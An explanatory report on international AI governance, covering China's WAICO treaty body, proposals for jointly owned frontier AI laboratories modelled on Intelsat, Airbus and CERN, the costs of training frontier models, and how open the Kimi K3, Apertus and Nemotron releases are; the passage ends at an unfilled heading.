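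Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included 12 Asian and 10 African states, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia and several Latin American countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July. One more country has signed since, bringing the total to 38.

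SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's land and people. Adding up the countries gives about 40% of each, and China alone has more than two-fifths of the group's people. India is not on the list, and The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no member of the G7 or the EU had joined either.

A signature usually doesn't bind a state until its government or parliament has also approved the treaty. China has ratified the agreement. Russia's government accepted it in November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, the state broadcaster Vesti reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. China is the depositary, which means it keeps the treaty and receives such notices.

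The Russian business site Klerk gives 26 November 2026 as the day the agreement takes effect (*Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*). It gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the date may apply only to Russia. The figure of 38 is therefore the number of signatures, and far fewer states may be bound by the treaty.

According to SESEC, WAICO has two main organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can create working groups and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. The Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo, in *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, cites a Brussels report that China has invited the European Commission to join. The Commission is not a state, so observer status seems to suit it best unless the agreement admits regional bodies as members,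 as ITER's does. The EU has joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains.

Published accounts contain very little about how members pay or leave, although Klerk reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement itself. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists "joint contribution" among the organisation's principles but gives no formula for dividing the cost. Neither SESEC nor the RCC describes a scale of dues, a procedure for suspending a member or a right to withdraw.

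The missing details matter to a poor country. If dues were based on income, it would pay very little, but it might not be able to afford an equal share of a large budget. If WAICO is funded by voluntary contributions, membership may cost nothing, but the donors will have most of the influence over what it does. A treaty without a withdrawal clause would also be harder to leave than CERN. Under the general law of treaties, a state could then leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it would have to give a year's notice.

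### What has happened since the signing

On 17 July, the day after the ceremony, China's planning commission and foreign ministry met the signatories in Shanghai. They discussed AI governance, industrial cooperation and how to set up and run WAICO, according to Sina's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026). At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics. An Iranian official told the Mehr news agency that some members liked the idea.

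Kazakhstan has offered to host a Central Asian office, and Cambodia has asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to an AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's site. China will manage the organisation's operations in the meantime, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, which paraphrases Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun.

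The concrete benefits so far are Chinese pledges. WAM's *Chinese President calls for equitable global AI governance* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, as well as AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and ASEAN. Divided among some 130 developing countries, the training places come to about eight per country each year. That could make a real difference to a small ministry, but it isn't enough to build a national AI industry.

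### An opening for poorer states, and for China

Most of WAICO's members have no frontier models and few advanced chips, so they will depend on foreign technology whether they join or not. Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO attracts them because it might supply AI capabilities. She adds that China may look like the steadier partner, since the US keeps changing its rules on foreign access to American models. Joining WAICO doesn't appear to stop a country from buying American services.

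Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, is far more critical of Beijing but accepts that its training programmes offer partner countries important opportunities. He also notes that Chinese technology is often cheaper and easier to install than Western alternatives. But he doubts Beijing would give up control of what it supplies. For example, a Chinese company's model might censor material on the right to protest wherever a customer ran it.

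Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, also writing for CEIAS, thinks WAICO helps China make its approach to AI seem normal. He expects this to happen gradually, as officials attend the same courses, adopt the same technical standards and come to treat Chinese practice as best practice. WAICO doesn't need power over its members' laws to have this effect. Basu expects China to build agreement inside WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the United Nations, where 38 states are about a fifth of the General Assembly. Blablová thinks Chinese norms are more likely to spread through equipment and models than through documents.

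Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions, but by the autumn 37 states besides China had signed up to this one. His evidence about what joining means still holds. Over the past decade, many countries bought Chinese technology and attended Chinese seminars without adopting Beijing's view of the internet as a whole. Caster himself calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than impactful so far.

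Both readings can be true. A weather-warning system can save lives in a country whose government later buys Chinese cloud services because its staff trained on them. For now, Blablová's description of WAICO as a container for activities China already runs with individual countries seems the most accurate, because nearly everything on offer comes from Beijing and not from a budget the Council controls.

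If China paid for the same training through WAICO's budget, the members could vote on who receives it, and China would find it harder to drop a country that had voted against it. As long as the aid is bilateral, a government that helps outvote China in the Council may have to ask China for training places the following year.

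## Proposals for a jointly built frontier AI laboratory

WAICO has members but no laboratory. Several researchers have instead first proposed a laboratory that would train frontier models and then worked out which governments should own it, though none of these laboratories exists yet.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a treaty organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and large technology companies. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers such as Canada, Germany and Japan combine their national AI efforts in one company. "CERN for AI"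 is a looser label for a publicly funded laboratory modelled on CERN in Geneva, and its supporters disagree about what it should research.

| | Forethought's project | Allied partnership | Airbus for AI | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | US and eight allies | US, allies and large companies | Middle powers, each through a company or public laboratory | Usually European states |
| Who may join later | States and large companies that buy shares and accept the rules | Not settled, but adversaries stay out | Not settled | Varies; CERN's own members must all agree |
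| Who votes | States, by shareholding | Nobody; the US decides after consulting | Not settled | One vote per state, if it copies CERN |
| Who holds the weights | Founders, in encrypted parts | The US, and perhaps licensed bodies in allied countries | National partners and anyone who downloads them | The laboratory |
| What it publishes | No weights without a two-thirds vote | No weights | Base models | Research, and models in some versions |
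| Who pays | Shareholders, above all the US | Governments, companies and investors | Governments, investors and customers | Governments |

### Intelsat: a closed start, then open membership

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, copied its design from Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global communications satellite system. After the Soviet Union put the first man in space in April 1961, President Kennedy wanted a quick American success, and one of the suggestions he accepted was a global satellite network. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own network, but US officials expected it to serve mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other nations.

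Within a month, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US government had decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations. It feared that the Soviet Union would stall talks at the UN, and it expected developing countries to demand one vote each. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements in August 1964, and the first satellite went up eight months later.

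Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with just over 60%. Later members could hold at most 17% between them, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American votes, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not stop them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

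In return for this early control, the United States had to promise to renegotiate. The permanent treaty, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), let any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, invest in the system. More than 60 states, including Algeria, India and Uganda, had accepted it by the time it took effect in February 1973. Taiwan left in December 1976, and the People's Republic of China joined in August 1977.

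Under the permanent treaty, each member's investment share equalled its share of the traffic, with a small minimum for members that used the satellites little or never. Every state had one vote in an assembly, but the board that ran the system gave more weight to large investors. Forethought reports that the treaty capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the satellites. All users paid the same price for the same service. A poor country could use the satellites on equal terms and own a small part of them, but it had little say in how the board ran them.

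Equal prices later contributed to the end of public ownership. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables forced Intelsat to lower its prices in rich countries, and because it could not charge different prices in different places, it had to lower them in poor countries too. Rich members saw less reason to support the system, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the American political motive for doing so. In 2001 the members privatised it. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), as amended, keeps an intergovernmental body to check that the company still provides a public service. The body is open to any member of the UN or the telecommunications agency.

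### Forethought's nine founders

Forethought presents its AGI plan as a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. These last four supply machines, parts or materials that chipmakers need, so they could slow an American project by refusing to sell. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chances that China will join later.

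The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Other governments and large companies could buy from a further 23%, but the companies would get no votes. The last 10% would go to all countries that follow certain rules, whether or not they join. The nine founders, with about 9% of the world's people, would therefore own 67%. Forethought concedes that this is unjust to most of humanity. It argues that a small group may be the only feasible way to have any international control, because the US government would not accept a project it did not largely run.

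With 52% of the votes, the United States could pass any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or setting limits on its behaviour, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). But the voting threshold may not protect the allies, because some shares carry no votes. Suppose the 10% for rule-keeping countries gives them only income, and companies buy 12 of the 23 points on sale, also without votes. Only 78% of the shares would then carry votes, and the American 52% would be exactly two-thirds of that. The only remaining check on the United States would be the consent of six founders, which Forethought's draft treaty text does not require.

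The allies would also have physical checks. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut them all down. If engineers can make it work, the project would encrypt the weights and split them among the nine founders, so that unlocking them would require at least six.

The public is unlikely to get the model weights. The draft treaty calls for models that nobody could realistically make unsafe by altering them, and a frontier model with published weights could hardly meet that standard because fine-tuning is cheap.

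Members would need the project's permission to train their own models with more than 10²⁷ operations, about 300 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. A country outside the project would count as "in good standing" if it accepted the same limit and did not attack members. It would get cheap but restricted hosted access, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would also get part of the 10% of shares that the project would divide among countries, half equally and half by population. Outside countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

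The shares could be worth a lot to a small country. If the project were worth $1.4 trillion, the 10% would be worth $140 billion. Togo, with just under ten million people, would get about $363 million from the half divided equally and $82 million from the other half, a total of roughly $45 a person. WAICO's published terms offer its members nothing comparable. But the project would decide which countries are in good standing, and Togo would have no vote on that decision unless it bought shares as a member.

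Forethought proposes starting with an interim treaty, as Intelsat's founders did. The members would agree on permanent terms within five years of reaching AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The United States had reasons to keep its promise to renegotiate Intelsat's terms. It needed radio frequencies, which an international body allocated by one vote per country, and ground stations on other countries' land. All sides also expected the American technical lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that an American lead in AGI might grow instead, which would make Washington less willing to give up power later. A country with AGI might also need its allies' chips and researchers less. It would therefore be a mistake to rely on renegotiation as firmly as Intelsat's members could.

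### An allied partnership without votes

Belfield expects the United States to concede even less to its allies. He thinks consensus, one vote per state, and votes tied to funding would each risk either deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks it more likely that the US government would make the decisions and only inform or consult its allies, who could complain or leave.

His model is the programme that built the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States leads and in which its partners are ranked in tiers. A country that pays more gets more of the technology, better chances of contracts and earlier deliveries. The programme also shows how little protection a partner without a vote has. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion and its firms were making parts for the jet when the United States removed it from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles.

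Belfield's partnership would include Taiwan but exclude China, because he thinks China's participation would carry too great a risk of espionage. The main computers would be in the United States, where its security services would protect them. The partnership could give the allies hosted access to the model or send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country. The licence holders could fine-tune the model and offer it locally, while inspectors checked that they did not copy it or give it dangerous abilities. Belfield compares this to a plant that enriches uranium and ships fuel to monitored power stations.

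If a pilot project succeeded, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else. Private laboratories would then have to join it or build smaller models. Belfield accepts that this might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. He still ranks the partnership above a purely private or purely American project on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and two other criteria, but last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. The legitimacy ranking is the easiest to dispute, because the allies would share the cost and the blame for decisions they could not block.

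He thinks allies have some leverage because they could withhold chipmaking machinery and researchers, and build a rival laboratory. But he questions how far Japan or South Korea would go, because both depend on the United States for defence.

### The argument for admitting everyone

In both American-led designs, founders are chosen for what they can contribute. Most countries have neither frontier laboratories nor a vital part of the chip industry, so they would join later, on terms others had written. In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives.

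People who want universal membership argue that everyone should belong because everyone bears the risk. If a laboratory lost control of a dangerous system, people in Nigeria could suffer as much as people in the United States. Belfield records a version of this argument in which shared risk gives everyone a claim to the benefits. Guterres's demand for a seat at the table goes further, since it would give everyone a say in which risks the laboratory takes.

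Forethought agrees that a UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, which could reduce the danger of a race or a war. It objects that such a project would be less feasible, would require more concessions to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council. A country that pays most of the cost may also leave if the others keep outvoting it, as the previous section explained.

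Intelsat's history offers some support to both sides. Before most countries had joined, the early American majority chose satellites that stay above one point on the Earth. These work with simpler ground stations and suited poor countries better than AT&T's design. Countries that had no part in the decision benefited from it, but only because the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for their loyalty.

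The Soviet Union launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small, partly because most long-distance Soviet communications were domestic. China would be a much stronger rival to a closed AI project, because it already has companies near the frontier and an organisation with 38 signatories.

The case for universal membership seems strongest for rules that bind countries outside the project, such as the training limit and the loss of AI trade. It is weaker for choosing contractors or timing a training run, which the people paying for the laboratory have to settle quickly. Forethought's plan has no assembly in which every state votes, but a treaty could separate the two kinds of decision, as Intelsat did with its assembly and its board. Every state would vote on the limits and on who is in good standing, and investors would run the laboratory.

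### CERN for AI and Airbus for AI

A laboratory could also publish its models, so that countries without a vote could still use them. This is easiest to imagine for a CERN for AI, since CERN publishes its results. CERN's members could increase their spending gradually by deciding on each new accelerator separately. Belfield thinks an AI project could do the same with each new computing cluster.

He thinks AI's military value seriously weakens the comparison with CERN. Particle physics has few direct military uses, which made it easier for rival countries to work together there. Members of a frontier AI laboratory would have more reason to spy on one another and keep results secret. A CERN for AI that studied only safety, or only uses such as medicine, would partly avoid this problem but would not give its members a frontier model.

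The European Commission used the comparison in February 2025 for its planned AI gigafactories, large computing centres for which it wanted to raise €20 billion. These would give companies and researchers computing power for their own projects, but would not by themselves produce a jointly owned model.

Tan and colleagues object that a research consortium spreads a fixed grant over perhaps twenty research agendas and has little reason to make a product that people want. National companies have also struggled to find users. In mid-2025, ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market for consumer chatbots, while the French company Mistral's assistant had less than 4% even in France.

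Their alternative is named after Airbus, which France and Germany set up to compete with American aircraft makers, and which Britain and Spain later joined. Ten named countries, including Canada and Singapore, and other middle powers would each choose a national partner, which could be a company such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere, or a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN. The partners would share the expensive first stage of training, which produces a general base model. Each would then adapt the model to its own languages and customers and run it in local data centres.

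Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) leaves the most difficult questions about ownership open. It proposes starting with four laboratories instead of twenty and rejects permanent national quotas for contributions, which should help the project avoid some of ITER's problems. But the partners could form a merged company, a cooperative or a loose federation, and the plan includes no voting rule for any of these and no way for countries to join later. It describes the project as a laboratory "for the rest of the world", but nearly all the countries it names are rich.

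Joining late would matter less if anyone could download the models. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan say that the laboratory would make its base models freely available. They estimate that the partners could then move up to 70% of their spending on basic training to specialised models and distribution. A non-member could use the same weights but would have no say in the training data or the date of the next release.

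Free models make it harder to earn the money back, because any cloud company could run the laboratory's published model without having paid to train it. Airbus, by contrast, sells aircraft that rivals can't copy. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that open source is not a business model. One option they discuss is to run the national partners as public utilities. A regulator would let each partner charge enough to recover the cost of its machines and earn a fixed return on them.

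Funding the laboratory like a regulated utility would be expensive because AI chips lose their value much faster than pipes or power lines. Suppose a utility spends $10 billion on equipment and may earn 8% a year. If the equipment lasts 40 years, customers must pay about $1.05 billion in the first year, of which $250 million replaces the equipment and $800 million is the return. If it lasts three years, they must pay about $4.1 billion in the first year. Customers could avoid that bill by using the same free model from a cheaper supplier, so governments would probably have to keep paying for training or promise to buy the partners' services.

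They might also have to be patient. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after it was founded. Aircraft stay on the market for decades, while AI companies release new models every few months.

### What a frontier model costs

Current AI, a non-profit that France helped to start in 2025, is one of the few well-funded public-interest projects. France provided €100 million, and the other backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and Salesforce. Stanciuc (2026) reports commitments of more than $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*. The backers do not expect a financial return.

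Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about 1,800 times Current AI's commitments, but the comparison greatly overstates the gap for a single model. The $725 billion covers four companies and includes warehouses, offices and cloud computing for other businesses. The companies will use much of the AI equipment to answer users' questions rather than to train models, and they will use it for many models over several years. A project that trains one model can rent machines for a few months.

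Training one model with 10²⁷ operations, the limit in Forethought's treaty, would cost roughly $1 billion. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the run takes about 690 million chip-hours, and Tan and colleagues put the price of 100,000 chip-hours at about $150,000, or $1.50 each. Finishing the run in 100 days would take about 290,000 chips. Buying them, with the buildings and networks they need, would cost more than $10 billion, which is consistent with Belfield's rule that a cluster costs roughly ten times as much as a run.

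The final training run is only part of the expense. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, mostly on experiments and unreleased models. The budget below assumes that such work costs $4 for every $1 spent on the final run, and that the project has 1,000 staff who cost $500,000 each.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Final training run | $1 billion |
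| Experiments, failed runs and fine-tuning | $4 billion |
| Staff for one year | $0.5 billion |
| Total | $5.5 billion |

By this estimate, Current AI would need about fourteen times its present commitments to develop one model, or two and a half times to pay for the final training run alone. The true figure could easily be half or double this, because companies rarely disclose the size of their training runs and the largest runs of 2026 may exceed 10²⁷ operations. The budget also excludes the cost of serving the model to the public. Still, Tan and colleagues give a similar figure of $2 billion for training a leading model. They also cite a 2024 projection by Cottier and others that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

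Forecasts of what the largest training run will cost at the end of the decade differ by up to a factor of 100. Forethought expects it to cost $1 trillion, while Belfield forecasts between $10 billion and $100 billion around 2030. Cottier and his colleagues found that costs were growing about 2.4-fold a year. If the largest run costs $1 billion in 2027, that rate would bring the figure to about $14 billion in 2030. A trillion dollars is more plausible as the price of a giant cluster used for several years than as the cost of one run.

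Who could found a laboratory depends heavily on which forecast is right. The ten countries named in the Airbus plan together produce about $25 trillion a year. A yearly budget of $5.5 billion would take about 0.02% of that, and Germany's share under CERN's formula would be about $1.1 billion. According to Tan and colleagues, the G7 governments had already committed more than $18 billion to public AI infrastructure in 2024 and 2025, though in separate national projects. At $5.5 billion a year, the middle powers could pay for a laboratory without the United States and could afford to give its models away. A $1 trillion run would take 4% of their annual output, more than most of them spend on defence, and they would almost certainly need American money and have to accept American terms.

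## Publishing the model so that anyone can run or rebuild it

A laboratory that gives its model away has to decide how much to publish. Others can run and alter the model with the weights alone, but to rebuild it they also need the code and the training data, or at least a usable description of the data. A model is fully open if it comes with all of these and a licence that allows rebuilding. Most models that companies call open, such as DeepSeek-R1, are only open-weight.

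### What each part of a release allows

Developers who publish a model's weights nearly always include the short program that runs them. An outsider who has both can use the model in private for as long as they have a machine for it. They can also fine-tune it on their own documents and record what happens inside it while it runs. But they can't find out what text it was trained on, so if the model does well on a law exam, they can't check whether the exam was in the training data.

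Training code shows how the developers filtered the text, the order in which they fed it to the model, and how strongly each batch changed the weights. Another laboratory can look for mistakes in the method or apply it to its own text, though different text will produce a different model.

If the training data is also published, a researcher can search it for a particular book or false medical claim, remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different stages of training. Without paying for a full training run, researchers can use these to see when the model picked up an ability.

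Repeating a whole training run is too expensive for most outside groups. Apertus 1.5 is a fully open Swiss model. Its developers trained the larger version, which has 70 billion weights, on 17 trillion tokens, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. That took about 6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion, or 7.1 × 10²⁴, operations, about twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and costs $1.50 an hour, repeating the run takes about five million chip-hours and costs about $7.4 million. A national research centre can afford that, but a university department usually can't. Most people who use the published data will search it without retraining the model.

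### When a model counts as open source

The Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit, has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998. Its 2024 definition of open-source AI requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, "without having to ask for permission". The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information", enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

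A developer can meet the last requirement without releasing all its training data. It may withhold patient records, for example, if it describes where they came from and how it processed them. It must also list all the training data that is publicly available or for sale, and say where to get it. Some free-software developers objected that nobody can rebuild a model from a description of data they can't see. But a stricter rule would exclude every model trained on patient records, however much else its developers published. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Initiative expects developers to share all the data they legally can.

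Few well-known models meet even this standard. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the description of training data that the definition requires. The report also says that a Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code for its model, Apertus, so Apertus seems not to be among the sixteen.

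### What licences take back

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its largest model, Kimi K3, on 27 July 2026. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets anyone use, alter and sell copies of the model free of charge, but it sets two conditions for larger businesses. Some examples show whom they affect:

| User | What Moonshot requires |
|---|---|
| A bank whose staff use K3 internally | Nothing beyond the general terms |
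| A start-up with $5 million a year in revenue that hosts K3 for other firms | Nothing beyond the general terms |
| A cloud company with $25 million a year in revenue that hosts models for other firms | A separate agreement before any commercial use |
| A phone app with K3 inside and $30 million a month in revenue | The words "Kimi K3" prominently on the screen |

The limit for hosting companies is $20 million a year in total revenue, so a cloud company can exceed it without earning anything from K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. The condition covers only commercial purposes, so a public computing centre that offered K3 to universities for free might not need an agreement, but the licence doesn't define "commercial".

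Moonshot has tightened its terms over time. Its K2 model of July 2025 came with only the condition about displaying the name, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. He credits the company for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

The licence hardly affects people who own enough chips to run K3 themselves. It matters more to everyone else, because they need a hosting company, and most hosting companies need Moonshot's permission. Willison found seven providers of K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. The matching prices may reflect similar costs, but a company that needs Moonshot's permission is in a weak position to undercut it.

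Apertus has a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. But anyone downloading version 1.5 from its main page must share an email address and username with the developers and accept a separate use policy. This is a small obstacle, but it doesn't fully fit the idea that anyone can use the model for any purpose without asking.

### Apertus, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra

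Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is a useful American comparison because its licence covers data as well as weights, according to a table by the cloud company DigitalOcean.

| | Apertus 1.5 (larger version) | Kimi K3 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Swiss public universities and supercomputing centre | Moonshot AI, China | Nvidia, United States |
| Weights, total | 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 550 billion |
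| Weights in use per token | 70 billion | 104 billion | 55 billion |
| Training data | Open data, with an account of its sources | Not published | At least some published |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, plus a use policy | Moonshot's own, with limits on large hosts | OpenMDW-1.1, which is permissive |
| Can an outsider rebuild it? | Roughly, for several million dollars | No | Only if the published data are close to complete |
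| Memory for the weights alone | 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each | 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each | 275 gigabytes at 4 bits each |

The Swiss release has gaps too. In July the developers promised a technical report, training pipelines and checkpoints "in the coming weeks". In August the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin graded the summary of training data that EU law requires. Its *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the summary a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, mainly because the developers declared that they had used web crawlers but gave no details. These grades apply only to the summary, and researchers can learn much more from the datasets themselves. The European Open Source AI Index found the data sheets for the first version of Apertus well documented.

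Apertus, the most open of the three models, is also the weakest. It remains well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Kimi K3 ranked third among all models and first among open ones on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Nemotron led the American open-weight models at its release but scored 47.7 on the same index, against 53.9 for Moonshot's earlier K2.6, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*.

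Meta has since released Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable open-weight model from the United States. It scored below Kimi K3 and two other Chinese models on a coding test, according to The Indian Express' *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play*.

### The gradient of publicness

A project can release everything and still give the public no say in it. *Public AI*, a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), judges projects by three features. A project has public attributes if people can obtain, inspect and reuse the system; public functions if it serves a public purpose; and public control if public bodies fund, govern or produce it. The white paper arranges six kinds of project along a "gradient of publicness".

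| Level | Kind of project | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company shares a component | PyTorch, a programming library from Meta |
| 2 | A company runs a platform that also serves public ends | Hugging Face Hub, where developers share models |
| 3 | Public computing centres | The EU's AI Factories |
| 4 | Public data or tools | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of speech recordings |
| 5 | A fully open model that depends on commercial computers | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI |
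| 6 | Public data, model and computers | Alia, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center |

Kimi K3 and Nemotron belong at level 1. Apertus fits level 6 because its developers trained it on Alps, a publicly owned supercomputer in Lugano. Alps runs on Nvidia's chips, so the white paper goes too far when it describes systems at this level as free from commercial dependencies.

The scale is more useful to a government deciding what to fund than to someone choosing a model. A person who downloads OLMo can do much the same with it as with Alia, although the two are on different levels. The levels differ in who can make the next version without asking a company for computing time. Anyone can use Apertus, and Swiss public institutions control it, but no foreign state has a vote on version 2.0, which the team plans for 2027.

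### Ten chips for the weights alone

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits each, which take up about 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a chip commonly used to run such models, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes ten H200s.

The actual file is larger, at 1.56 terabytes. K3's number format adds a shared scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight, and some parts of the model probably use more. Holding the file in memory takes twelve chips, and conversations in progress need additional memory. Since these chips usually come eight to a server, the practical minimum is two servers, with sixteen chips in total.

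An operator running K3 has to buy enough chips to hold the whole model in memory, even though it uses only 104 billion weights for any one token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* explains that the model is divided into 896 groups of weights, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. The next token may need a different 16, so all of them have to be in memory. Using only 16 at a time does save arithmetic and electricity.

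At an assumed $35,000 each, sixteen chips cost $560,000, not counting the rest of the servers, networking and electricity. Renting them costs $210,000 to $420,000 a year, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Newer chips have about twice the memory, so one server would be enough, but it would also cost several hundred thousand dollars.

| Who | Can they download K3? | Can they run it? |
|---|---|---|
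| Student with a laptop and a 2-terabyte disk | Yes, in about three days at 50 megabits a second | Only at a uselessly low speed |
| University department with one eight-chip server | Yes, in three and a half hours at a gigabit a second | No, the server has 1.1 terabytes of chip memory |
| Ministry with $600,000 and a few engineers | Yes | Yes, for its own staff |
| Large cloud company | Yes | Yes, but needs an agreement with Moonshot to sell access |

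The student's laptop would have to read the weights from disk as it needed them. Each token would require reading about 55 gigabytes, which takes about eight seconds on a fast disk, so a 1,000-token answer would take more than two hours.

Even organisations that can afford the chips may find hosted access cheaper. If each employee asks 20 questions a day, with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per question, hosted access costs about 2 cents a question, or $105 per employee a year, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. An employer would need about 2,000 such employees before renting its own sixteen chips, at the lower price, cost no more than hosted access. If the model reasons at length and uses 5,000 output tokens per answer, about 500 employees would be enough. Neither figure includes the cost of engineers to keep the machines running, so a small public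 body would need reasons other than price to run K3 itself.

### What is being built for everyone else

Developers face obstacles besides hardware. Mozilla found that 79% of developers who add AI to their products use open models, but only 53% of teams put the result into service. Cost, security and maintenance stop the others. Mozilla and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, are building a free software package to help with these problems, with the Canadian government's support.

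The package consists of an open standard and a working system. The standard defines how the parts of an AI system connect, so that users can replace any part with a better one. An organisation can install the working system on its own machines and control who may see what. A small manufacturer could use it to search its manuals and past project files without sending them to anyone.

Mila and Mozilla expect to publish working versions for business, government and public-interest uses within six months, and hope to solve the whole problem in two years. The project has started with $5 million, and the Canadian hardware company Hypertec is adding $1 million. That would be enough to buy the chips for only about ten installations of Kimi K3, so the project can't do much to lower the price of hardware. Its software will be most useful to organisations that choose a smaller model.

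Developers make smaller models mainly in two ways. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate a large one. In quantisation, they store each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. The Apertus team used both to make sixteen compact models, according to CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre that runs Alps. Sieker and colleagues report that outsiders shared more than 500 altered versions of DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, most of them quantised.

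In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before, according to its overview *Open-weight models*. The student can't run Kimi K3, but if that pattern holds, a home computer will be able to run a model about as good before long.

Some public bodies run the models for people instead, which means users again rely on hosted access. CSCS offers Apertus 1.5 to Swiss academics over the internet, and Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) announces a public chat service where people can use the smaller model without logging in.

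### How far open models lag behind

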